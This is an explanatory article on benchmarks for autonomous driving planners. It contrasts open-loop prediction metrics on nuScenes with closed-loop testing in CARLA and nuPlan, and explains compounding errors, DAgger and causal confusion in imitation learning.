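# Benchmarks for closed-loop driving under distribution shift, and why prediction accuracy does not measure robustness

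## What does it mean to test a driving system in closed loop and under distribution shift?

A self-driving system uses sensor data to decide, many times a second, where the car should go next. In open-loop evaluation, researchers run the system on a recorded drive and score its output, which doesn't affect the rest of the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the system controls the car, usually in a simulator, so its actions affect what it observes next.

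Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those in the test. Situations that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and those that differ from it in a way that matters for driving are out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether a test includes distribution shift is separate from whether it is closed-loop. A researcher can run an open-loop test in a new city, or a closed-loop test on streets that also appear in the training data, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the other.

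### Planners and how they learn

The planner chooses the car's future path and speed, and the ego vehicle is the car it controls. Traditional designs put the planner near the end of a pipeline, where it uses the output of one module that detects objects and another that predicts their motion. An end-to-end model is a learned system that turns sensor data into a driving plan or control commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end even if it keeps internal maps and lists of objects, as long as it is trained with the final driving as the goal. The usual output is a series of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds.

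Most of these models learn by imitation, which means that training adjusts the model until its output in each recorded situation is close to what an expert driver did. The model also receives a route instruction, because the same view of a junction may call for a left turn on one trip and a right turn on the next. In a simulator, the expert is often a program with access to the true position of every object. Researchers call a planner that works from these positions instead of sensor data a privileged planner.

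### One left turn, tested twice

For example, a car might be twenty metres from the entry to a junction where its route turns left, and cameras have recorded a human driver making the same turn.

In open loop, the system receives the images from one moment in a recording of a human's drive and outputs a path. A scoring program measures the distance between this path and the one the human drove (the displacement error), or checks whether the path would leave the road or hit something in the recording. If the system turned too late and its path would have put the car over the far kerb, the next image still comes from where the human driver was, in the middle of the lane, and the system starts afresh from there. Because the recording doesn't respond to the system's output, the test is easy to run and exactly repeatable. But as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026)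 notes, it cannot measure how errors accumulate, how road users affect one another, or whether the system can recover from a mistake.

Two datasets supply most of the recordings. nuScenes contains 1,000 driving sequences from Boston and Singapore, with camera data, lidar data and labelled objects. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator that starts from the recorded scenes.

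In closed loop, the car has to carry out the same late plan. A controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. nuPlan's own controller first finds the commands that best follow the plan, then uses a simplified vehicle model to compute where those commands take the car. The simulator moves the car there and produces the next observation from the new position. The car is now running wide and pointing a few degrees off, closer to the kerb than the human driver ever was, and the next plan has to start from there. CARLA, the simulator that researchers use most for this kind of test, models towns and traffic with game-engine graphics and renders new camera and lidar data as the car moves. It runs at 20 steps a second, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), so a five-second turn contains 100 steps at which an error can grow or shrink.

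*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) makes almost exactly this comparison. Its open-loop test uses NAVSIM, a benchmark drawn from nuPlan's recordings that checks a four-second plan from a recorded frame for problems such as collisions and leaving the road. Its closed-loop test uses 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving data. Four leading end-to-end models produced acceptable plans in 86–95% of NAVSIM's turn scenes under a strict rule. When the same models drove in the simulators, they passed between 9% and 68% of the turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. In about nine of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle, so other traffic had little to do with the failures.

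The gap could in principle come from the images, since the two halves show different scenes and reconstructed images differ slightly from real ones. Gao and colleagues checked for rendering artefacts and found that these did not account for the failures. They also made a cleaner comparison within one simulator. When a model named garage planned from positions on the human drive, its plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of the frames inside junctions. When garage was driving and planned from positions it had reached itself, the figure was 12%.

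### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

A simulation also needs a rule for how other road users behave. Non-reactive traffic repeats its recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. If the system takes the left turn more slowly than the human did, the car behind still arrives on its old schedule and may drive into it, a crash that a real driver would have avoided by braking. Reactive traffic adjusts to the vehicles around it. In nuPlan's version, simulated cars follow the centre line of their lane and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based on the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that reactive traffic reduces false collisions and lets scenes run for longer.

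Reactive traffic may react only in limited ways, though. In nuPlan's reactive mode, cars can brake for the ego vehicle but cannot swerve around it, and pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded motion because the designers judged them too hard to model. nuPlan also gives planners the positions of objects and does not render new camera images, so its closed-loop test does not test whether the system would have detected those objects.

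### Where the shift comes from

A system can operate outside its training data for three reasons, and a benchmark may cover only one of them.

The scene itself may be new. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) takes a CARLA scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road and replaces the pedestrian with an animal. The car should still brake, but a model that has learned to brake for the appearance of a pedestrian rather than for anything in its path will keep going. Road layouts, obstacles and weather can also be unfamiliar. Karnchanachari and colleagues left heavy rain and night driving out of nuPlan, so an ordinary wet night is unfamiliar to a model trained only on nuPlan.

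Behaviour can change even when everything looks familiar. Pittsburgh drivers have their own customs about who goes first at a left turn, which is one reason nuPlan includes the city. A planner trained elsewhere could detect every car at a Pittsburgh junction correctly and still misjudge which of them is about to move. The ego vehicle may also have to behave differently. In one *Fail2Drive* situation, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait, a response that standard CARLA training data rarely include.

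The last source of distribution shift is the system's own errors, which can cause a shift without any change in the world. A small error puts the car somewhere the expert never was, and the training data contain little about what to do from there. Karnchanachari and colleagues call this by its usual name, covariate shift. The errors are said to compound, because each one can lead to more. Even a small error can cause a failure, though the evidence here comes from small samples. Gao and colleagues took left turns that a model could pass and rotated the car by 4° at the entry to the junction. Depending on the model, the rotation caused failures in 3 of 17, 5 of 27 or 14 of 44 turns, and only when it was to one particular side. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

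*RoG-DAgger* (2026) also measures time-to-collision, the seconds left before a crash if everyone holds course. Times were much lower when SimLingo, a camera-based end-to-end model, was driving than in its training data. It drove on Jia, Yang and colleagues' *Bench2Drive* (2024), a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one difficult situation on each. Those routes are dense with interactions, so some of the difference probably comes from the choice of routes rather than the model's mistakes.

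Shift caused by the system's own errors is the only kind that requires the system to be driving. An open-loop test can include new cities, strange objects and foreign customs, but it never places the car where the system's last mistake would have taken it. It is just as common for closed-loop tests to leave out unfamiliar situations. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that CARLA benchmarks typically reuse the situations from training. A system that does well on them has shown that it can handle its own errors in familiar surroundings.

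### Why held-out data from the same cities are a weak test

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on data held out from training. In driving datasets, the held-out data mostly comes from the same streets as the training data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that about 80% of nuScenes validation samples and 85% of its test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of NAVSIM test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

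Poh and colleagues then measured how much this overlap affects scores. They trained each model on the original division of the data and again on a new division that keeps whole districts apart, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when trained on the separated districts. A baseline that receives only the car's own motion, and so cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive had the largest loss. Its gap was 6.9 points where the original training data included a drive through the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is hard to explain unless the model had memorised places.

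Löwens and colleagues report a contrary finding. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, one model's score did not drop on a test that partly uses re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues, who discuss this result, repeated the removal with two other models on the original recordings, and scores on Pittsburgh scenes fell by about 11 points. The motion-only baseline lost 3.3 points, so recognising places does not explain the whole drop. Whether memorised streets still help once the images are re-rendered is an open question, but they do seem to help on ordinary held-out recordings, so those scenes are less new than the word "held-out" suggests.

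Driving behaviour differs even less between the training and held-out data. Both contain the same local customs, and most of the driving is undemanding. Jia and colleagues cite a count in which around 75% of nuScenes frames require only driving straight ahead. The held-out recordings also contain no states that result from the system's own errors, because a human driver reached every position in them, as Gao and colleagues observe of NAVSIM's recordings.

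### Scoring a drive

Closed-loop tests in CARLA mostly report two numbers. The Driving Score (DS) starts from the percentage of the route that the car completed and multiplies it by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averages the results over all routes:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

Here *n* is the number of routes, *R<sub>i</sub>* the percentage of route *i* completed, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* the factor for the *j*-th infraction on that route. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the rules of the simulator's public competition, set the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. *Bench2Drive* uses the same values. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

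The Success Rate (SR) is the share of routes that the car finishes in time and without a disqualifying infraction:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{n_{\text{success}}}{n}$$

Jia and colleagues' success rate (SR) counts a drive with any traffic violation as a failure, so the drive that scored 42 fails. Systems with the same driving score (DS) can therefore have very different success rates. A system that finishes every route but runs one red light on each has a DS of 70 and an SR of 0. Another that drives 70% of the routes perfectly and never leaves the start on the rest has 70 on both.

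When penalties are multiplied, a car can score higher by abandoning its route than by finishing it. A car that runs a red light in every tenth of its route scores 2.8 if it finishes, but 10.3 if it stops after three tenths. CARLA's organisers explain that competitors noticed this and began to look for the best moment to stop. The competition has therefore used a different penalty since March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* adds up a coefficient for each infraction (0.70 for a vehicle collision, 0.40 for a red light) and divides the completed percentage of the route by one plus the sum. The same car now scores 13.6 if it stops after three tenths and 20 if it finishes. The drive that scored 42 now scores 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or about 47.6. The organisers advise against comparing scores across the two versions. *Bench2Drive* and *Fail2Drive* still multiply penalties.

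Scoring rules also differ in how they treat slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of scoring the *Bench2Drive* routes. The stricter one multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car is too slow, while the looser one measures speed separately and relaxes the time limit. Hydra-NeXt gets a driving score of 65.89 under the stricter rule and 73.86 under the looser one.

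Even with the formula fixed, some of the score may come from the controller. *Bench2Drive*'s default controller computes one steering angle from the model's waypoints and another toward a target point on the route, and uses the second when that angle is smaller or when the car is tracking badly. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that in some situations this overrode the model's steering in more than half of all frames. They switched the override off and reran two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route subset. VAD's DS barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49, but UniAD's fell from 53.42 to 19.76. With the default controller, a dummy that used no sensor data, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered at the target point scored 48.57. Scores on ten routes are noisy, but a 34-point fall is hard to attribute to noise, and it suggests that most of UniAD's score on those routes came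 from the controller's steering.

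## What does a prediction benchmark such as the nuScenes challenge measure?

In a prediction benchmark, a model receives a few seconds of recorded traffic and forecasts what comes next. The score measures how far the forecast is from the recording. Because the model never drives, the score does not depend on how a drive turns out, as a closed-loop score does.

In the nuScenes prediction challenge, models forecast the paths of other road users in recorded driving scenes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators drew boxes around the objects in two frames per second and gave each object an identity that lasts through the scene. Joining each road user's boxes gives a recorded path with a position every half second, and the model's task is to continue that path from a given moment.

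Models can also use a detailed map, a feature that set nuScenes apart from other forecasting datasets when it appeared. A later expansion of the map for the challenge added lane paths and the connections between them. Early models represented the map and traffic as a single overhead image. Later models represent lanes and past movements as lists of points, which Fong and colleagues say preserves more of the map's structure and works well with fewer parameters.

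The test data for the 2020 nuScenes challenge contain 2,073 scenes from Boston and 1,189 from Singapore, according to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the CARNOVEL benchmark. The training data also come from both cities, so a separate score for Singapore doesn't show how a model copes with a new city. Three of the models the paper compares take a privileged overhead view of the scene as input, so their scores reflect only forecasting errors, not detection errors.

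### Displacement errors and the best of several guesses

The basic measures are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T\rVert$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the recorded position at step *t*, *ŝ<sub>t</sub>* is the forecast position, *T* is the number of steps, and the bars mean straight-line distance.

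A driver nearing a junction may turn or go straight, and the recording up to that point may give no sign of which. A single forecast halfway between the two would end on the kerb. Challenges therefore let a model submit several forecasts and score only the closest of them:

$$\text{minADE}_k = \min_{i=1,\dots,k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}^{\,i}_t - s_t\rVert$$

Waymo's *motion prediction* page, which documents the robotaxi company's similar challenge, defines minADE as the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of *k* forecasts. minFDE is the same minimum, measured only at the last step. A miss occurs when none of the *k* forecasts comes within a set distance of the recording. For nuScenes, HyperAI's *Trajectory Prediction On Nuscenes* lists entries by minADE over five and ten forecasts, minFDE for a single forecast, two miss rates, and the share of forecasts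 that leave the road.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a van has broken down in its lane, 40 metres ahead. In the recording, the driver takes 2.5 seconds to move 3.5 metres across into the next lane and stays there. A model makes five forecasts of the next six seconds, each with 12 positions. One forecast follows the recorded path with a constant error of 0.3 metres. The other four continue straight ahead at the same speed and run into the van. Their only error is their sideways distance from the recorded path, which gives them an ADE of about 2.7 metres and an FDE of 3.5 metres.

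The minADE over five forecasts is 0.3 metres, an excellent score. Scoring only the best forecast is defensible when predicting another car, because a planner that receives all five forecasts can keep clear of both the car's current lane and the lane it may move into. But if the car behind the van is the ego vehicle, the planner has to commit to one path, and minADE doesn't measure which of the five it would choose. If it ranks one of the four straight paths first, the car hits the van.

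Scoring only the top-ranked path would reveal that choice, but it still wouldn't measure safety, because the formula doesn't include the van. Braking evenly to a stop over six seconds takes the car 30 metres, well short of the van. This safe plan has an ADE of about 11.7 metres, compared with 2.7 metres for driving into the van. Its FDE is about 30.2 metres, because the recorded driver is 30 metres further down the road by then.

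The gap between the best forecast and the top-ranked one is large in practice too. In HyperAI's table, teamcc's entry has a minADE over five forecasts of 2.28 metres, against 3.70 for the Physics Oracle entry. With a single forecast the order reverses, and the final error is 15.95 metres for teamcc and 9.09 for Physics Oracle. About 31% of teamcc's forecasts leave the road, compared with 12% for Physics Oracle. Filos and colleagues list an ADE of 3.87 metres for one forecast from the model CoverNet and 2.41 metres for the best of five. Their own method, robust imitative planning, had the lowest single-forecast errors in their comparison.

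### Scoring the ego vehicle's own path

Filos and colleagues label these challenge results "open-loop planning", although the challenge concerns the paths of other road users. Most of the literature uses that label for a separate nuScenes evaluation, which compares the ego vehicle's planned path with the human driver's. In this evaluation the model submits only one path, usually six waypoints over three seconds, so the best-of-*k* problem doesn't arise. Papers report the average displacement error, which they call L2 error, and a collision rate, the share of planned paths or waypoints at which the ego vehicle would overlap another object. Fong and colleagues point out that nuScenes never officially supported planning as a task but became the default dataset for open-loop planning.

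The same formula means different things in the two tasks. Another driver's recorded path is what happened, and the forecast had no influence on it. The ego vehicle's recorded path is one of several choices that may have been acceptable, such as stopping behind a van or going round it. The inputs also differ, because a car measures its own speed and acceleration directly, and these largely determine its position over the next three seconds.

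### How far speed and acceleration go

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a planner could score without camera or lidar data. Its network, AD-MLP, receives only 21 numbers. Twelve give the car's position and heading in four past frames, six give its current velocity and acceleration, including rotation, and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network has three layers, and the reported layer sizes imply about 283,000 adjustable weights.

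Given only past positions, AD-MLP had an average L2 error of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29. VAD, the best camera-based model in the comparison, had an error of 0.37 metres. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues calculate that this difference amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819.

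Two of AD-MLP's inputs, the command and the past positions, need some caution. The command partly reveals the path the model has to predict, because researchers derive it from the recording. They set it to "left" if the human driver moves more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. VAD and several other models in the comparison receive the same kind of command, so this can't explain why AD-MLP does about as well as they do. The past positions are more questionable because they come from a human's driving, while a system driving the car would have only its own history.

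Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and removed the past positions from the model's inputs. Their Ego-MLP uses only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle (the car's heading) and the command. They also scored every model's paths with the same code, whereas Zhai and colleagues had taken the other models' results from the VAD paper. The table gives Li and colleagues' averages over one, two and three seconds. "Ego motion" means the planner receives data on the car's own movement. The last column is the share of paths that hit the edge of the road.

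| Planner | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed and go straight | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD with ego motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD without ego motion | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD with ego motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD without ego motion | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

Ego-MLP matches the camera-based models VAD and UniAD on L2 error and comes close on collisions, even though it can't detect other cars. Without data on the car's own motion, VAD and UniAD have a larger L2 error than a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

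Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect objects, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres and its collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%. When they kept the original images and halved the speed reading, the L2 error rose to 3.19 metres. A planner that relies this heavily on its current speed could be dangerous on a road where the right speed is about to change.

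VAD can learn useful information from images. When Li and colleagues blanked the cameras of the version without ego motion, its L2 error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres and its collision rate rose about sevenfold. But when the model is given the car's speed, it seldom needs the images to score well on nuScenes.

The main reason is that most of the data is straight driving. Li and colleagues put the share at 73.9%, which is close to the count Jia and colleagues cite, and 87% of the evaluation samples have the command to go straight. Zhai and colleagues found that nearly 70% of heading changes in the training data stay within 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Fong and colleagues accept the finding and think the three-second horizon and the dataset's small size may have strengthened the effect, but they regard the underlying flaw as a problem with open-loop evaluation in general.

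### What collision and road-edge measures added

A collision rate should catch plans that would hit another road user, but the usual way of computing it on nuScenes was crude. The scoring program draws the other road users onto a grid and checks whether the ego vehicle's box overlaps an occupied cell. With cells 0.5 metres wide, Zhai and colleagues found that about 2% of the recorded human paths counted as collisions, although the drivers had hit nothing. With 0.6-metre cells, the figure for the validation data was 3.0%. The models' reported collision rates were mostly well below 1%, so the grid's errors were larger than the differences researchers wanted to measure.

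Li and colleagues found further faults in the usual collision code. It kept the ego vehicle's box pointing in its starting direction, so during a turn it could miss real overlaps and report false ones. It also averaged over time steps, so a path that hit something at one step out of six counted as a sixth of a collision. They reduced the cells to 0.1 metres, estimated the vehicle's heading from its path, and counted any path with an overlap as one collision. Their collision rates therefore aren't comparable with those of Zhai and colleagues. Both methods are still biased because the other traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle.

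The curb collision rate, a newer measure of how often planned paths hit the road edge, separates planners that look alike on the older measures. Ego-MLP and UniAD with ego motion have the same collision rate, 0.37%, but Ego-MLP's paths hit the road edge almost twice as often. A planner that always goes straight does badly on the curb measure, at 8.62%, which makes sense because it ignores bends.

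The road-edge measure also showed that a system could lower its collision rate while driving less safely. UniAD's last step normally adjusts its planned path away from other road users. In Li and colleagues' test, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it avoided a few cars by moving the path towards the kerb.

A planner can do well on the road-edge measure without driving well. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its road-edge rate fell to 1.23%, half the normal figure. A car can also legitimately cross some marked edges, and human drivers sometimes did.

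All these measures can mislead when they are averaged over mostly straight driving. When Li and colleagues also trained their simple camera-based planner to recognise the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Turns make up only 13% of the test, so the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, and anyone choosing by that rate would have rejected the planner that handled turns better.

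### Where these scores are useful

Displacement errors are a reasonable test for a pipeline's forecasting module. The test compares forecasts with recorded motion in real traffic, is repeatable, and takes little compute. Li and colleagues note that simulators still have difficulty reproducing how people behave and what sensors record, so closed-loop results also differ from real-world performance.

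A one-metre error in forecasting the position of a car that is about to cut in can cause a crash, while the same error for a car far behind may have no effect. Since 2020, the nuScenes object detection task has included a measure that accounts for this difference. It compares the plan a planner makes from a detector's output with the plan it makes from human labels, so an error counts to the extent that it changes the plan.

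Some of the similarity between nuScenes training and test data is deliberate. Fong and colleagues compared 32 object detectors across three datasets and found that the median score on nuScenes differed by 1.6% between validation and test data, with a correlation of 99.7%. They see this as a strength because it makes rankings stable. The comparison covers detectors rather than forecasters, but the scenes come from the same dataset.

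The results on ego motion date from 2023 and concern the planners of that time. They changed how researchers report planning on nuScenes, though the old numbers still appear. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) added a road-edge measure to L2 error and collisions, and also tested its planner in closed loop in CARLA. It noted that the published code for VAD and for an older model, ST-P3, calculates both L2 error and collisions differently from UniAD's, so figures copied from one paper into another may not be comparable. Li and colleagues report a worse problem with ST-P3's own results, which is that near the end of each clip its code took the "recorded" future path from a different scene.

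By 2025 Fong and colleagues were calling for the field to move to closed-loop simulation. Guan and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that displacement errors alone provide limited evidence of safe driving. In 2026, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* still lists nuScenes planning scores, alongside results from a newer Waymo dataset that adds a score based on human ratings. But it describes open-loop scores as "auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality".

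## Why can a planner with small prediction errors still lose control?

Displacement error measures a single plan made at one recorded moment. During a drive, each plan starts from wherever the earlier ones have put the car, so how a small error develops matters more than its initial size. It may fade, settle into a harmless offset or grow until the car leaves the road. Even on familiar streets, several mechanisms can make an error grow or make it matter more than its size suggests.

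### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a planner makes *T* decisions on a drive. In the situations an expert driver gets into, the planner's action differs from the expert's with average probability *e*. The planner's total error is the number of steps on which the car does something wrong.

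Up to its first mistake, the planner is exactly where the expert would have been. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most *e<sub>t</sub>*, the planner's error rate at that step in the expert's situations. After that the car may be somewhere the training data don't cover, and a low error rate on expert data puts no limit on what it does there. In the worst case, all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from the mistake onwards are bad. Adding up over every step at which the first mistake could come gives:

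$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is *e* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2, about half the final bound.

With an error rate of one in 10,000, the sum allows an average of about 0.5 bad steps on a five-second turn in CARLA (100 steps) and about 50 on a 50-second drive (1,000 steps). The drive is ten times as long but can have a hundred times as many bad steps, even though the planner's error rate on recordings is the same.

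The quadratic bound is a worst case that allows for a planner that never gets back on course. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions. If the planner recovers within *k* steps of each mistake, the cost is at most about *k* × *e* × *T*, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive. With a recovery time of one second, or 20 steps, the 50-second drive has about 2 bad steps instead of 50.

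Ross and colleagues' paper also introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains a planner on the situations its own driving produces. The current planner drives, the expert labels each situation with the action the expert would have taken, and the planner trains again on all the data collected so far. The error rate *e* is now measured on the planner's own situations, so the expected number of mistakes on a drive is *eT*. If a single mistake adds at most *u* to the penalty for the rest of the drive, even when the expert drives from then on, the total extra penalty is at most *u* × *e* × *T*.

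*u* depends on how easily an expert could recover from a wrong action. It is a small constant if the expert could correct the mistake within a few steps, and the bound is then linear. But *u* can be as large as *T* if one wrong action sends the car over an edge, which makes the bound quadratic again. The two error rates also aren't interchangeable, because a planner trained with DAgger has to fit odd positions as well as normal ones, and its *e* may well be higher.

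Ross and colleagues tested the idea in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A linear model trained on a human's demonstrations used the game's images to steer the kart at a fixed speed. Training on more human laps didn't reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were similar and rarely included recoveries. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 data points per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a model trained only on the expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

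These are video games and very simple models. Larger networks make fewer mistakes per step, but a planner's positions still differ from an expert's, as Gao and colleagues' tests of garage showed.

### When actions are continuous

The derivation treats each action as right or wrong. Steering angles are continuous, so a learned angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. By that standard, *e* would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

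Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that the worst case is more severe when actions are continuous. They studied stable systems, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast by itself. Even for these systems, they constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on the expert's demonstrations makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

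The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. A correction that stabilises one destabilises the other, but an imitator that follows the expert closely has to apply some correction. Applying no control would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. In a simulation of one such problem, applying no control produced larger errors at first, but they didn't build up, and it eventually did better than every learned policy.

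These are constructed systems, and the proof doesn't show how often driving resembles them. The same paper shows that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, created that spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations and recording how the expert corrected for it. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

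Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is unnecessary to query the expert repeatedly, contrary to the usual argument for DAgger. But their approach and DAgger both supply examples from just off the expert's path, and both work much better than adding more demonstrations on that path, which suggests that planners lose control because they lack off-path examples.

### Equal errors with unequal costs

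Displacement error measures distance regardless of direction, so the smaller of two errors can be the more dangerous. Suppose a human driver follows a straight lane at 10 metres per second, and two planners each plan the next three seconds. The first planner's path points 0.5° to the left of the lane, so after 30 metres it ends 30 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.26 metres, from the human's position. The second planner follows the lane exactly but drives 1 metre per second slower, so its path ends 3 metres short. The second plan's final displacement error is more than eleven times as large as the first's.

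If nothing corrects the heading, the first car is 0.87 metres off course after ten seconds. A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so the first car is over the line. The slower car is still in the middle of its lane, 10 metres behind where the human was. Being behind is harmless on an empty road, but it might not be when merging in front of a lorry.

The planner's behaviour off centre determines whether its heading gets corrected. Suppose another planner has the same 0.5° bias, but aims at a point on the centre line 20 metres ahead whenever the car is off centre. The car stops drifting about 17 centimetres to the left, where the correction cancels the bias. On a recording of a human who kept to the centre, this planner produces the same plans, and so gets the same errors, as the one that drifts out of the lane.

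DAgger would expose the difference between those two planners, but it counts every disagreement with the expert equally, however serious the consequences. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always chooses to go straight on, which is very easy to imitate. A planner that drives off immediately could therefore disagree with the expert less often than one that stays on the road and makes small steering errors. The paper instead weights each error by an estimate of how much it will worsen performance over the rest of the task.

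### Cues that fail once the planner drives

A planner can also predict the expert's actions well by relying on something that accompanies those actions but doesn't cause them. This is called causal confusion, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) describes its typical result as low open-loop error but poor closed-loop performance.

The driver's previous action is the simplest such cue. At 20 steps a second, a driver is nearly always pressing the same pedal as one step earlier. If a driver switches between throttle and brake six times in a minute, a model that always repeats the previous action is wrong on 6 of 1,200 steps, an error rate of 0.5%. But those six steps are the only ones on which the driver switched pedals. When the model drives, the previous action is its own, so if it starts on the throttle, it never brakes.

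de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. They added a misleading signal to the input in simulated control tasks. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), which repeats the experiment, explains that with the previous action in the input, a standard imitator learns to copy it. In that replication, the standard imitation methods all failed.

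De Haan and colleagues' remedy is evidence about the mechanism. They trained a policy that could work under many assumptions about which inputs cause the expert's action, then chose between the assumptions by letting the policy act or by asking the expert. They couldn't choose from the recordings alone, because an input that reliably accompanies a real cause predicts the expert's action in the recordings as well as the cause does.

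Adding the signal by hand makes the test artificial. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) argues that the problem also arises without it when a model receives several past observations, since these can reveal the previous action. The paper's method needs no trial driving, but only because the researchers decided in advance that the previous action was the misleading cue.

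In Li and colleagues' tests, the planner VAD depended more on its speed reading than on its cameras. This doesn't prove causal confusion, because a car's speed does limit where it can be in three seconds.

#### The inertia problem

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports a clearer case in the CARLA simulator. The model received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command. It needed the speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake. But in the training data, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stationary at the next step, so low speed strongly predicts no throttle. Once the model has stopped the car for any reason, the low speed becomes a cue to stay stopped. The paper calls this the inertia problem.

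"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" measured inertia failures on NoCrash, its benchmark of 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, where an episode fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. Models were trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a simulated expert, and the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the models trained on 10 hours completed the most routes. The problem occurred even though the training set included the usual kind of recovery data, collected by adding noise to the expert's controls.

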